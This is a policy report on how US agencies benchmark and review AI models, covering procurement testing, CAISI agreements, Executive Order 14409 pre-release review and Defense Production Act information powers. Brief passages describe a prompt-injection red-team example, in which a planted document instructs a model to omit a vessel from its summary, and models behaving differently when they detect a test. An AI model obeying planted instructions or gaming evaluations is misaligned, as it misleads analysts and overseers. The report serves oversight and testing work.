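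Comparing many models also increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists. Eight models make 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, comparisons with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would appear to find a difference in 1.4 pairs on average. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for each comparison or by running a second test on the two or three leading models.

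### Attacks by experts and trials with users

Automated red-teaming can repeat known attacks with little effort, but people still have to invent attacks that suit a particular mission. In the shipping example, an expert might hide an instruction in a captured document telling the model to leave one vessel out of its summary. If the model follows the instruction, an enemy could do the same by planting a document where American analysts would collect it. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that the department's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell do this work, because government staff can draw on classified knowledge of how enemies operate.

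A model can do well in all these tests and still not help its users much, so DIU wants to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together. In the shipping example, testers could randomly assign similar sets of reports to analysts with and without the model, then measure accuracy, time and workload. They would need to include the time analysts spend checking the model's answers, or they would overstate the time saved.

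Testing a model by itself would not reveal that its users can trust it too little or too much. In the Air Combat Evolution programme, run by the defence research agency DARPA, test pilots could override an AI that was flying in simulated combat. The Federation of American Scientists reports that they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics. War on the Rocks puts more emphasis on the risk that fluent recommendations with precise coordinates may lead operators to accept targets they should have questioned.

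Officials already compare models informally. Vincent reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said users of the Maven targeting system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. These comments are useful for deciding what to test, but they are weak evidence of quality, because people may prefer a less accurate model that is quicker or writes more smoothly. Michael was also defending the department's decision to drop Anthropic, and he compared Anthropic's models with newer versions of a competitor's.

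The software around a model can matter as much as the model. One official told Vincent that a task that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, including the lack of an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests to a model directly. This is one person's estimate, but it shows why an agency should test the whole system its staff will use. Testing the model alone would not reveal, for example, that a portal cannot connect it to their files or email.

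### What distorts the results

The most common error is probably weak elicitation, in which testers fail to bring out a model's full ability. A buyer can do this unknowingly, for example by giving every model the same short prompt when one needs more detailed instructions. If A's score comes from a carefully written prompt and B's from a rough one, the 10-point gap may reflect the testers' effort more than the models' ability. Vendors can advise on how to set up their own models, but the agency should finalise the set-up before the scored test begins so that a vendor can't keep adjusting it until the score looks good.

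A contaminated benchmark, one whose questions have leaked, can also hide the gap between two models. Suppose 10 of the 50 tasks have leaked to model B, which now solves all 10 and still solves 58 per cent of the other 40. Its expected score rises from 29 to about 33, almost level with A, though B is no better at the work. Testers can check for leaks by writing new tasks of similar difficulty. A model that does much better on the old tasks has probably seen some of them before.

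A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Artificial files, invented names and an unusually neat folder of documents can reveal a test. This matters most when testing whether an agent will exceed its instructions, because good behaviour in an obvious test is poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Agencies have an advantage because they can build realistic tasks from the large amounts of real work they hold. They can also compare a model's test results with logs of how it behaves in use.

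The model an agency tests may not be the one its staff receive. The vendor may tune a model for the kind of task in the trial, or run it with more computing power than it will provide under the contract. This is not necessarily cheating, since the agency may have asked for a military version. But the result applies only to that version with those settings, so testers should record both, then repeat some of the tasks on the service that staff are using.

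A classified benchmark needs people who know the mission, understand AI testing and hold security clearances. Few people meet all three requirements, so a small group may write the tasks, set up the models and score the answers, and its mistakes can affect the whole programme. Bringing in outside experts takes time if they need clearances first. *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (Vincent, 2026) describes a plan to speed up clearances for startups. If it works, more small testing companies could take on classified work, though the agency would still need its own experts to judge what they produced.

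### Help from CAISI for federal buyers

Many agencies will never have enough specialists to design their own tests. On 18 March 2026, CAISI announced an agreement to help GSA evaluate AI for federal purchasers. The work centres on USAi, a GSA platform where agencies can try out and compare generative AI tools. More than 25 agencies were using it by June, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, 2026, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*).

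CAISI agreed to provide software and advice on methods. GSA said CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal workflows. The two bodies also planned to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the guidelines will cover tests before deployment, while separate tools will help agencies measure performance afterwards.

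The agreement could save agencies a lot of duplicated work, and CAISI's experience with unreleased models should help GSA avoid weak elicitation. But it does not oblige any agency to test before it buys, and CAISI is a small body with other duties. Because GSA built USAi for the general federal workforce, its tests are more likely to cover research and drafting than intelligence analysis or targeting. Defence agencies could reuse the methods, but they would have to write most of the tasks themselves.

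### What Memorandum 11 requires

Besides its rules on purchasing, Memorandum 11 would give defence and intelligence agencies common testing methods. Section 5(f) requires the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) by 3 October. These must include ways of checking that high-security AI systems meet requirements and keep working over time.

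The methods go first to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, and are then published only "where appropriate". None seem to have been published so far. The agencies may still have met the deadline, since the methods could be under review or classified. Until some are public, vendors and outside experts cannot tell what standard a model has to meet.

Section 4(b) of the memorandum covers an AI test range where agencies could try systems for national security uses under realistic conditions. The memorandum called for a roadmap on computing resources within 90 days, by 3 September. The roadmap was to include setting up the range if money was available, but the memorandum set no deadline for building it. It is unclear whether officials finished the roadmap. Even if they did, the agencies would still need funds, secure computers and staff before they could test anything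 there.

Another provision could let agencies keep testing a company's models after they stop using them in operations. Section 3(b) directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements". Continued testing would be valuable if the company were still among the leading developers, because foreign states and criminals might be using its products even after the US military had stopped.

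Civilian work on standards continues alongside the memorandum. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a group of outside organisations that will draft TEVV standards for private standards bodies to develop. Another group in the consortium will work with the intelligence agencies' research arm on problems such as flawed reasoning and leaks of sensitive information. The draft standards may give vendors an early idea of what the government will ask for, but defence agencies could adopt different rules.

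### Is continuous benchmarking worth the cost?

Continuous benchmarking means repeating tests throughout a model's service, especially after updates. The Federation of American Scientists wants the department to start this testing before it awards a contract and continue after deployment. It also proposes a central store of benchmarks and results under CDAO, the department's AI office. An agency could use the store to see whether a new version had become worse at a task and whether another agency had already found the fault. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that CDAO has since changed its name but kept its existing programmes.

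In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions of dollars, and proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The benchmarking cost is only a rough guide, because the memo's example of an advanced model is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Models that work through long tasks use far more computing power per question, though the price of computing has also fallen.

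Expert time may be harder to find than money. If an expert needs half an hour to score each answer, a 360-task test takes 180 hours per model, or more than four working weeks for one person. With three models that each change monthly, scoring every version would take about 6,500 hours a year, or the full-time work of roughly four experts. The Department of Defense as a whole can spare that many, but it would be much harder for one office that needs cleared specialists in a narrow subject.

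The 30-day limit in the department's AI strategy leaves little time for testing. Delay keeps staff on an older model, but an article in War on the Rocks argues that rushed evaluation can be self-defeating, because operators will avoid a system whose failures nobody has studied. The memo proposes no fixed timetable but recommends that the department study how often to retest, because experts have not agreed.

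An agency doesn't need to repeat every test after every update. It could run several hundred automatically scored tasks overnight, and call in experts only if the scores change sharply, the vendor reports a major revision or staff want to use the model for something new. Small updates to a drafting assistant could then reach users within days. Automatic tests may miss faults that nobody thought to test for, so experts should also examine a random sample of real work done with the model from time to time.

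The department could still skip such tests when it is in a hurry, because its strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a benchmarking rule that exists only in department policy, but not one that Congress wrote into law.

The case for slower and more expensive testing is strongest where mistakes can kill people. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 38-day Operation Epic Fury. A model that made no errors in 360 independent targeting tasks could still have a true error rate as high as about 0.8 per cent (3 ÷ 360, a standard approximation at 95 per cent confidence). At 1,000 targets a day, human reviewers would have to catch up to about eight wrong recommendations daily. To lower that limit to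 one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 tasks without an error, and they would have to start again if an update changed how the model chose targets.

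## What do governments learn from models that companies submit before release?

By the time an agency tests a model it has bought, criminals and foreign states can usually use it too. Testing before release gives officials time to warn the owners of vulnerable systems. In the United States, such testing depends on the developer's consent, which officials now seek through CAISI's agreements with individual companies and through a framework that the White House completed in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409. Officials have said how many evaluations CAISI has carried out, but very little about the results.

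### CAISI's agreements, 2024 to 2026

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and reached its first two testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave CAISI access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". They covered only those two companies and did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

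The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the institute's work still centres on whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

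Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta and Nvidia also develop advanced models but were not among the five, so whether every major American frontier lab was now taking part, as Tom's Hardware concluded, depends on which companies count as one.

The agreements let CAISI test models before release and after deployment. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that they also allow testing in classified settings, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government. In a classified setting, testers can use secret knowledge, such as how a foreign intelligence service breaks into networks, without revealing it to the developer's other staff or to the public.

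The versions with reduced or removed safeguards help testers tell whether a model scores low because it lacks the ability or because its safeguards work. Suppose the public version of a model completes 2 of 100 attack tasks. If the version without safeguards also completes 2, the model is weak at these tasks and a jailbreak would add little. If it completes 40, the safeguards are stopping most of the attacks the model could carry out, and officials have good reason to ask how easily someone could get around them.

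The developer still chooses what to submit, and public accounts of the agreements mention no duty to wait for CAISI's results before releasing a model or to fix what CAISI finds. CAISI also has no statute of its own. Its leadership has been unstable, so a company deciding how much to reveal may reasonably be unsure who will run the centre in six months. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he became director, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic.

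A testing agreement doesn't guarantee that government testers will be the first to find a problem. In June 2026, after reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, alarmed officials cut off access to the model with an export-control order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the model was already public and that the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether CAISI had tested Fable 5 or found the same weakness.

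### Executive Order 14409, step by step

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump signed the order on 2 June, partly in response. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a system for examining such models. The section put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, in charge. NIST, CAISI's parent body, has only a consulting role.

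Section 3(a) of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

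Officials must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

A threshold turns an uncertain measurement into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the threshold is 50 successes on 100 independent tasks. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would reach it by luck about 18 per cent of the time. Weak elicitation could cause a more serious error. If better tools would raise that model's success rate to 60 per cent, it would belong on the list, but testers who did not provide those tools would leave it off about four times in five.

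The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. The Federation suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Independent assessment would take extra time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the centres could check the benchmark before a given model arrived.

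Under section 3(b) of the order, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, they can provide access "for a period of up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release may come weeks before the public one, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so giving officials access for three days would still be consistent with the order.

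How much officials can learn in that time depends heavily on computing power, which section 3 does not mention. Suppose they want to run 30 difficult tasks 20 times each, and each attempt takes an AI agent 10 hours. The 6,000 hours of work would take one copy of the model 250 days, or 25 copies running at once 10 days. A developer could therefore grant the full 30 days and still limit what officials find by restricting how many copies they can run.

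The order requires "appropriate" protection for the developer's secrets, including rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming results. If so, officials could learn things that test scores alone would not show.

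Developers can "collaborate" with the government to choose the trusted partners that receive a covered model early. This is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure. For example, a bank or power company could use the model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers had a similar tool. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and gives rejected organisations no way to appeal.

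Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use section 3 as the legal basis for requiring a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt forced to seek permission could not sue under section 3(c) alone.

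The two schemes overlap, but they would not reveal the same things:

| | CAISI's agreements | The framework under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA; the NSA's director designates models |
| Main risks | Cyber, biological and chemical | Cyber |
| Timing | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
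| Safeguards | Developers often reduce or remove them | The order does not specify |
| Effect on customers | None stated | Officials help choose who gets early access |

### How the framework has worked

Officials were influencing releases before the framework existed. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the US government had asked for the limited release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites an 8 July report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

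In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which organisations could use the newest models early. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because the government can control who uses a model first without formally controlling its release.

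The framework was ready by 1 August. White House staff went over it with selected companies on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies in the process would get the details. Some details have leaked, and the framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, but exempts open ones. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, adds that developers host the models in secure environments and that their own employees have limited use of them during the 30 days. The limit on employees would be important if the report is right, because the order's text does not restrict a company's internal use of a new model.

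OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest known case of a submission. Altman said in early September that the company had submitted it for review and that the process was "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. He also said the company was working closely with the safety institutes in the United States and Britain, so it is hard to tell which body did which tests. When officials lifted the export controls, Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government on future models, but this does not show which models it has since submitted.

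Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. The administration appears to have released no findings from the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the testers found dangers the developers had missed, or whether any developer changed a model as a result. A "productive" review could be one that uncovered a serious flaw or one that went smoothly and found nothing.

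A lawsuit has produced more evidence, although the government released none of the records. Its list of withheld documents includes 28 communications to AI labs between 25 June and 17 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Almost all are emails, and they identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The labs had submitted these partners' names in confidential customer lists. This is good evidence that officials were reviewing customers at least five weeks before the framework was complete. The earliest message is dated one day before OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, which suggests but does not prove a connection.

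The government has thus learned who the developers' most important customers are, as well as what the models can do. Officials can use this information to decide which hospitals, banks or utilities need help first. The information is also commercially valuable, and knowing which customers a company most wants to serve would give a government more influence over that company.

On 29 September six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a turn towards a lighter approach, which the president called "self-policing". Neither step is known to have changed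 the framework. The accord's outside evaluators could produce more evidence about models, but the companies have not promised to give the government everything the evaluators find.

### Where allied governments fit

Who gets access first also matters to UK AISI, the British institute. Section 3 does not mention foreign governments. If UK AISI counts as an "other trusted partner", it might have to wait up to 30 days for a covered model, and American officials would help decide whether it got the model. If it does not count, a developer could send the model to UK AISI and the US government on the same day without departing from the order's text.

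The unpublished framework may prevent developers from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the points still unclear in October.

If the United States kept allies waiting, it would also lose a second chance to find dangerous capabilities before release. Suppose American and British testers each have a 70 per cent chance of finding a certain dangerous capability. If they work independently and share what they find, there is a 91 per cent chance that at least one team will find it (1 − 0.3²). The benefit is smaller if both teams use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things. There is no benefit if the British team gets the model too late for its findings to affect the release.

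There is a case for letting American testers go first. The developers are American, a new model's cyber skills could be useful to hostile states, and every additional copy or user account creates another opportunity for theft. But a short head start would reduce the risk of theft almost as much as a full month would, provided the allied testers have good security.

### The fight over publication

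The decision to keep the framework private drew objections from the left and the right. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). In September more than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Several senators had already written to the administration with questions.

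Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) sets out the group's complaint that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The White House says companies make those choices.

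The group asked the court to make the agencies search for the records by 15 September and hand over whatever they could by the end of the month, as the proposed order that Protect Democracy (2026) filed shows. It later narrowed its request to four things:

- the text of the framework
- the terms on which AI companies join Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration launched in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws
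- the documents that identify trusted partners
- the legal authority for the framework and for Gold Eagle

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Its reasons appear in a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld document without revealing its contents:

| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
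| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, 24 May | 7 pages | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages about trusted partners | 46 pages | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The list contains no record described as terms for joining Gold Eagle. For the legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which it withheld. Executive Order 14409 cites the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" and names no statute, so outsiders still cannot check the government's legal reasoning. In the documents it reviewed in early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claims.

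The national security claim may conflict with an earlier White House statement. In TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson defended the secrecy by saying that the government need not broadcast material just because it is unclassified. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information. The two positions may be consistent if the spokesperson meant other documents, or only parts of the framework. But a judge may want to know how much of a seven-page document that officials went over with companies is classified.

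### Does secrecy favour established firms?

A company that has seen the framework can plan for it, because it knows roughly when to contact the government, how long a review will take and what security it needs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this helps the biggest labs because officials mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings. A new company might build a powerful closed model and arrange its launch before learning that the government expects a month of access to it.

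Early access also gives customers an advantage, because a security firm on the trusted list can build products with a new model weeks before its competitors can. If officials tend to choose large, familiar organisations, the developers that already serve those organisations will also benefit.

But the rules place most of the burden on large developers. Semafor, citing Politico, reports that the reviews cover only the top products of US developers and exempt cheaper AI software. Open models are exempt too, so most small companies would face no delay. The firms with the strongest complaint are therefore the few that are close to the frontier, keep their models closed and have no established relationship with the White House. Publishing the entry rules would remove much of their disadvantage.

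### What needs to stay classified

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, beyond the risk that developers would train on them. Some tasks may be based on unfixed flaws or on techniques that American spies use. Detailed results could also tell a hostile state which model to steal and what to use it for.

Semafor's commentator makes a broader case for privacy. He thinks the government does not yet have much of a safety standard to hide, because knowledge of AI safety is still mostly in the private sector. He sees the reviews as useful mainly because they give the government early knowledge of new capabilities, including some it might use in its own cyber operations. This is plausible, but methods need more outside scrutiny when they are immature.

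*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds that determine which models are tested, while keeping the test methods classified. Export controls have long worked this way. The government published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds at which its rules applied, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept secret how it assessed the technology. For AI, officials could publish a simple threshold based on computing power or broad capabilities, and models that met it would go on to the classified tests.

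A developer could avoid a public screen by keeping a model just below the threshold. Computing power is also an increasingly poor guide to capability as developers find more efficient methods, so officials would have to revise the screen often. But they could set the threshold low, even if it caught some harmless models, because those models would only go through further testing.

Officials could give critics much of what they want without revealing test questions or unpatched flaws. They could publish how long reviews last, who may use a submitted model, how a developer can dispute a designation and what qualifies an organisation as a trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST base the partner criteria on an organisation's function, such as running a power grid. The government could also publish how many models it has reviewed and how often developers made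 changes afterwards, which would give the public its first real evidence of whether the scheme works.

### Is it voluntary if refusing could cost a company contracts?

Developers can legally refuse to submit a model because no statute requires it, and Section 3(c) rules out using the order to create a licence. The White House also says it does not approve releases.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a Substack essay by hightechir, describes incentives for companies to take part even without an explicit threat. The benchmark is classified, so a developer has to approach the government to find out whether its model is covered. Officials help choose the early users, so taking part can bring a commercial advantage. Companies may also cooperate to prevent stricter rules.

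The threat of losing contracts gives companies a reason to submit models for review, but probably not the strongest one. Suppose a review costs a company $100 million in delayed sales. If refusing puts only a $200 million contract at risk, the ceiling of each of the Department of Defense's July 2025 awards, then refusing costs more on average when the chance of losing the contract is above 50 per cent. If the government could also block sales worth $5 billion, a 2 per cent chance of losing those sales would be enough to match the cost of the review. The June export-control order made such a block much easier to imagine. Mondaq's *License To Model*, a law firm's analysis, describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls.

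Evidence on whether contracts push companies to accept pre-release review is indirect. The Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. This shows that the government will cut off a major supplier over a disagreement, but the disagreement was not about testing. Anthropic had a testing agreement with the Commerce Department throughout, and this did not protect its military business. No public case shows a company losing a contract because it refused a pre-release review. Still, companies do seem to connect safety with contracts. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that technology firms were offering safety ideas in August to keep receiving federal contracts.

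The Center for American Progress calls the system licensing in all but name. That description fits the GPT-5.6 release fairly well, since OpenAI changed the launch at the government's request and waited for approval to expand it. Whether it fits the framework since August is less clear, because outsiders do not know whether a developer has refused a request or released a model over officials' objections. The system is best described as legally voluntary but hard for a large American lab to refuse.

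Pressure also affects what the government learns. A developer that takes part out of fear has a reason to do the minimum, submitting the model and allowing the tests but volunteering nothing about unexpected results from its own laboratory. Officials who want the next company to submit may hesitate to record that a review was useless. And pressure works best on companies with federal contracts, American customers and closed models, so the government will tend to learn least about developers that have none of these.

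A statute could make the consequences of refusal clear. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has given Congress. Under the bill, registered outside evaluators would review the largest developers and report imminent dangers to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of extreme harm. A large developer would benefit from some of these limits, and the bill would override some state laws. But a company could give evaluators bad news about its model knowing that a judge would decide whether to block it, rather than the officials who also buy its products.

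## What information can the US government demand under the Defense Production Act?

A developer must by law respond to a valid demand for information under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, although it can refuse to submit a model for testing before release. The power covers far more companies than the government buys from, and officials can use it without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

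Congress passed *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) less than three months into the Korean War to help the government shift industry to military production. The Act had seven titles, and Congress let four of them lapse by 1953, including those on seizing property and controlling wages and prices, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Of the three that remain, Title I lets the President put defence orders ahead of other orders and allocate materials. Title III provides loans, purchases and other financial help to expand production. Title VII contains general provisions, including section 705. A 2012 executive order delegated the section 705 power to the Commerce Department, as Bullock and colleagues explain, and BIS exercises it there.

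### Who has to answer, and what officials can ask for

Section 705 applies to "any person", which includes individuals, companies, other organised groups, and state and local governments. BIS could question an AI developer, its cloud provider or a former engineer, even if they have never had a federal contract. Foreign developers are harder to reach, because a court can enforce a subpoena only in a district where the recipient lives, does business or can be found. A Chinese laboratory with no American office or customers could probably ignore a subpoena.

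The statute gives officials several ways to obtain information:

| Power in section 705 | A possible use with an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Obtain information and require reports | A list of the large training runs planned for the next six months |
| Require the keeping of records | An order to keep logs of what internal AI agents do |
| Inspect books, records, other writings, premises or property | A visit to a data centre to see how it protects model weights |
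| Take sworn testimony | Questions under oath to the head of a safety team |

The record-keeping power could be the most useful of these for AI. A request for documents fails if the company never wrote the information down, but under section 705, officials can tell a company to start keeping a record now and ask for it in three months.

The Act also protects those who must respond. A company does not have to send its original documents elsewhere if it supplies sworn copies or agrees with the government on what the documents contain. A witness under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of the testimony. Under Section 707, anyone who complies with an order does not have to pay damages for doing so, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that hands over customers' records under an order would therefore have a defence if a customer sued.

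### What the demand has to be for

Officials can demand only information that is "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. The statute expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. These studies are probably the more useful basis for demanding information about AI, because officials can study an industry without first giving it a subsidy or placing a priority order.

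Congress has defined "national defense" to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, which may be "cyber-based". Presidents have made use of this broad definition. In October 2026, for example, the Trump administration invoked the Act to spend $150 million on raising petrol and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Critics think the Act now covers too much. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) describes the law as a general-purpose tool for presidents to intervene in the economy.

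The industrial base consists of domestic firms that supply goods or services for national defence, or could reasonably be expected to. OpenAI, Google and xAI clearly qualify because they sell models to the Department of Defense. Anthropic probably qualifies because it supplied the department until recently and could do so again.

It is less clear how far officials can ask about a product's dangers, as opposed to an industry's ability to make it, and this became part of the dispute over the AI reporting rule. Earlier surveys offer some support for asking about security. Bullock and colleagues note that a 2018 BIS study of suppliers for the C-17 military transport aircraft included more than ten pages on physical and cyber security. Asking how a developer protects its model weights would be similar. Nothing in that study is as close to the question of whether a model could help someone make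 a biological weapon, though officials could connect that question to homeland security.

Before officials use section 705, the statute requires a competent authority to define the scope and purpose of the inquiry. Officials must also make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has "adequate and authoritative data".

The second check means that voluntary testing could narrow what the government may demand. If CAISI has already measured a model's cyber skills, BIS would have to consider whether those results give it the information it needs. Often they would not, because tests of one company's model don't cover a competitor's model or either company's training plans for next year.

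If BIS wants a standing regulation instead of a single survey, section 709 requires it to publish the regulation and allow at least 30 days for comment, unless the matter is urgent and the regulation temporary. The Act exempts such regulations from the usual federal rule-making procedures, but not from the provisions that let companies challenge agencies in court.

### What happens if a company refuses

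If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order it to testify or produce documents. If the company still refuses, the court can punish it for contempt. For other violations, such as failing to file a required report, the government can seek an injunction under section 706.

Wilful refusal is also a crime. Section 705 sets a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both, and a general sentencing law (18 U.S.C. § 3571) raises the maximum fine for an organisation to $200,000. Either fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Contempt is a more serious threat because a judge can fine the company for every day it refuses to comply. Executives may also worry more about prison than about a fine the company would pay.

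A false answer can carry a heavier penalty than no answer. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a separate crime, punishable by up to five years in prison. A company that objects to a question therefore has good reason to challenge it in court instead of giving a misleading reply.

### Who may see the answers

If a company requests confidential treatment when it hands over information, section 705(d) bars officials from publishing or disclosing that information unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer.

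The exception gives the President a lot of discretion. Section 705(d) does not require the government to warn the company or get a judge's approval before releasing its information. A president could, for example, publish evidence of a dangerous weakness so that hospitals and power companies could protect themselves.

The statute does not make clear whether sharing the information with another agency counts as disclosure. If it does, BIS might need a presidential determination before telling the NSA about an alarming result. If it does not, a developer's training plans could reach agencies that buy from its competitors. Sharing the information with a foreign body such as UK AISI looks more like disclosure than sharing it within the US government. BIS could avoid some of these disputes by stating in its original demand which bodies will see the answers.

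### How BIS carries out an industrial base assessment

BIS calls its compulsory surveys industrial base assessments. An assessment usually begins when another agency wants to know about a supply problem, such as a part that only one factory makes. BIS agrees on the scope and purpose with that agency and checks what data the government already holds.

Staff then write a questionnaire, usually with help from the agency that asked for the study, and may test it on a few companies. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House budget office must approve any set of questions an agency puts to ten or more people or companies. BIS sends the questionnaire with a deadline and a notice that recipients must respond. Typical questions cover products, suppliers, staffing, investment and production capacity.

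Analysts check the replies for gaps and contradictions, follow up with companies where necessary, and combine the replies into a report. The report generally gives industry-wide figures so that readers cannot identify any single company's reply. BIS publishes some of these reports and keeps others within government.

One recent example is a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, which the Department of Defense and BIS announced in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. The survey covers how the cost and time needed to qualify printed parts for defence use are holding the technology back, and the department wants to use the answers to remove those barriers. There are no findings yet, but officials could learn, for instance, whether most delays come from one approval test that several military services repeat.

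BIS also studied the supply chains for American information and communications technology in a report completed in February 2022. It has much less experience with AI. When Bullock and colleagues wrote in July 2024, BIS had last assessed the American AI sector in 1994.

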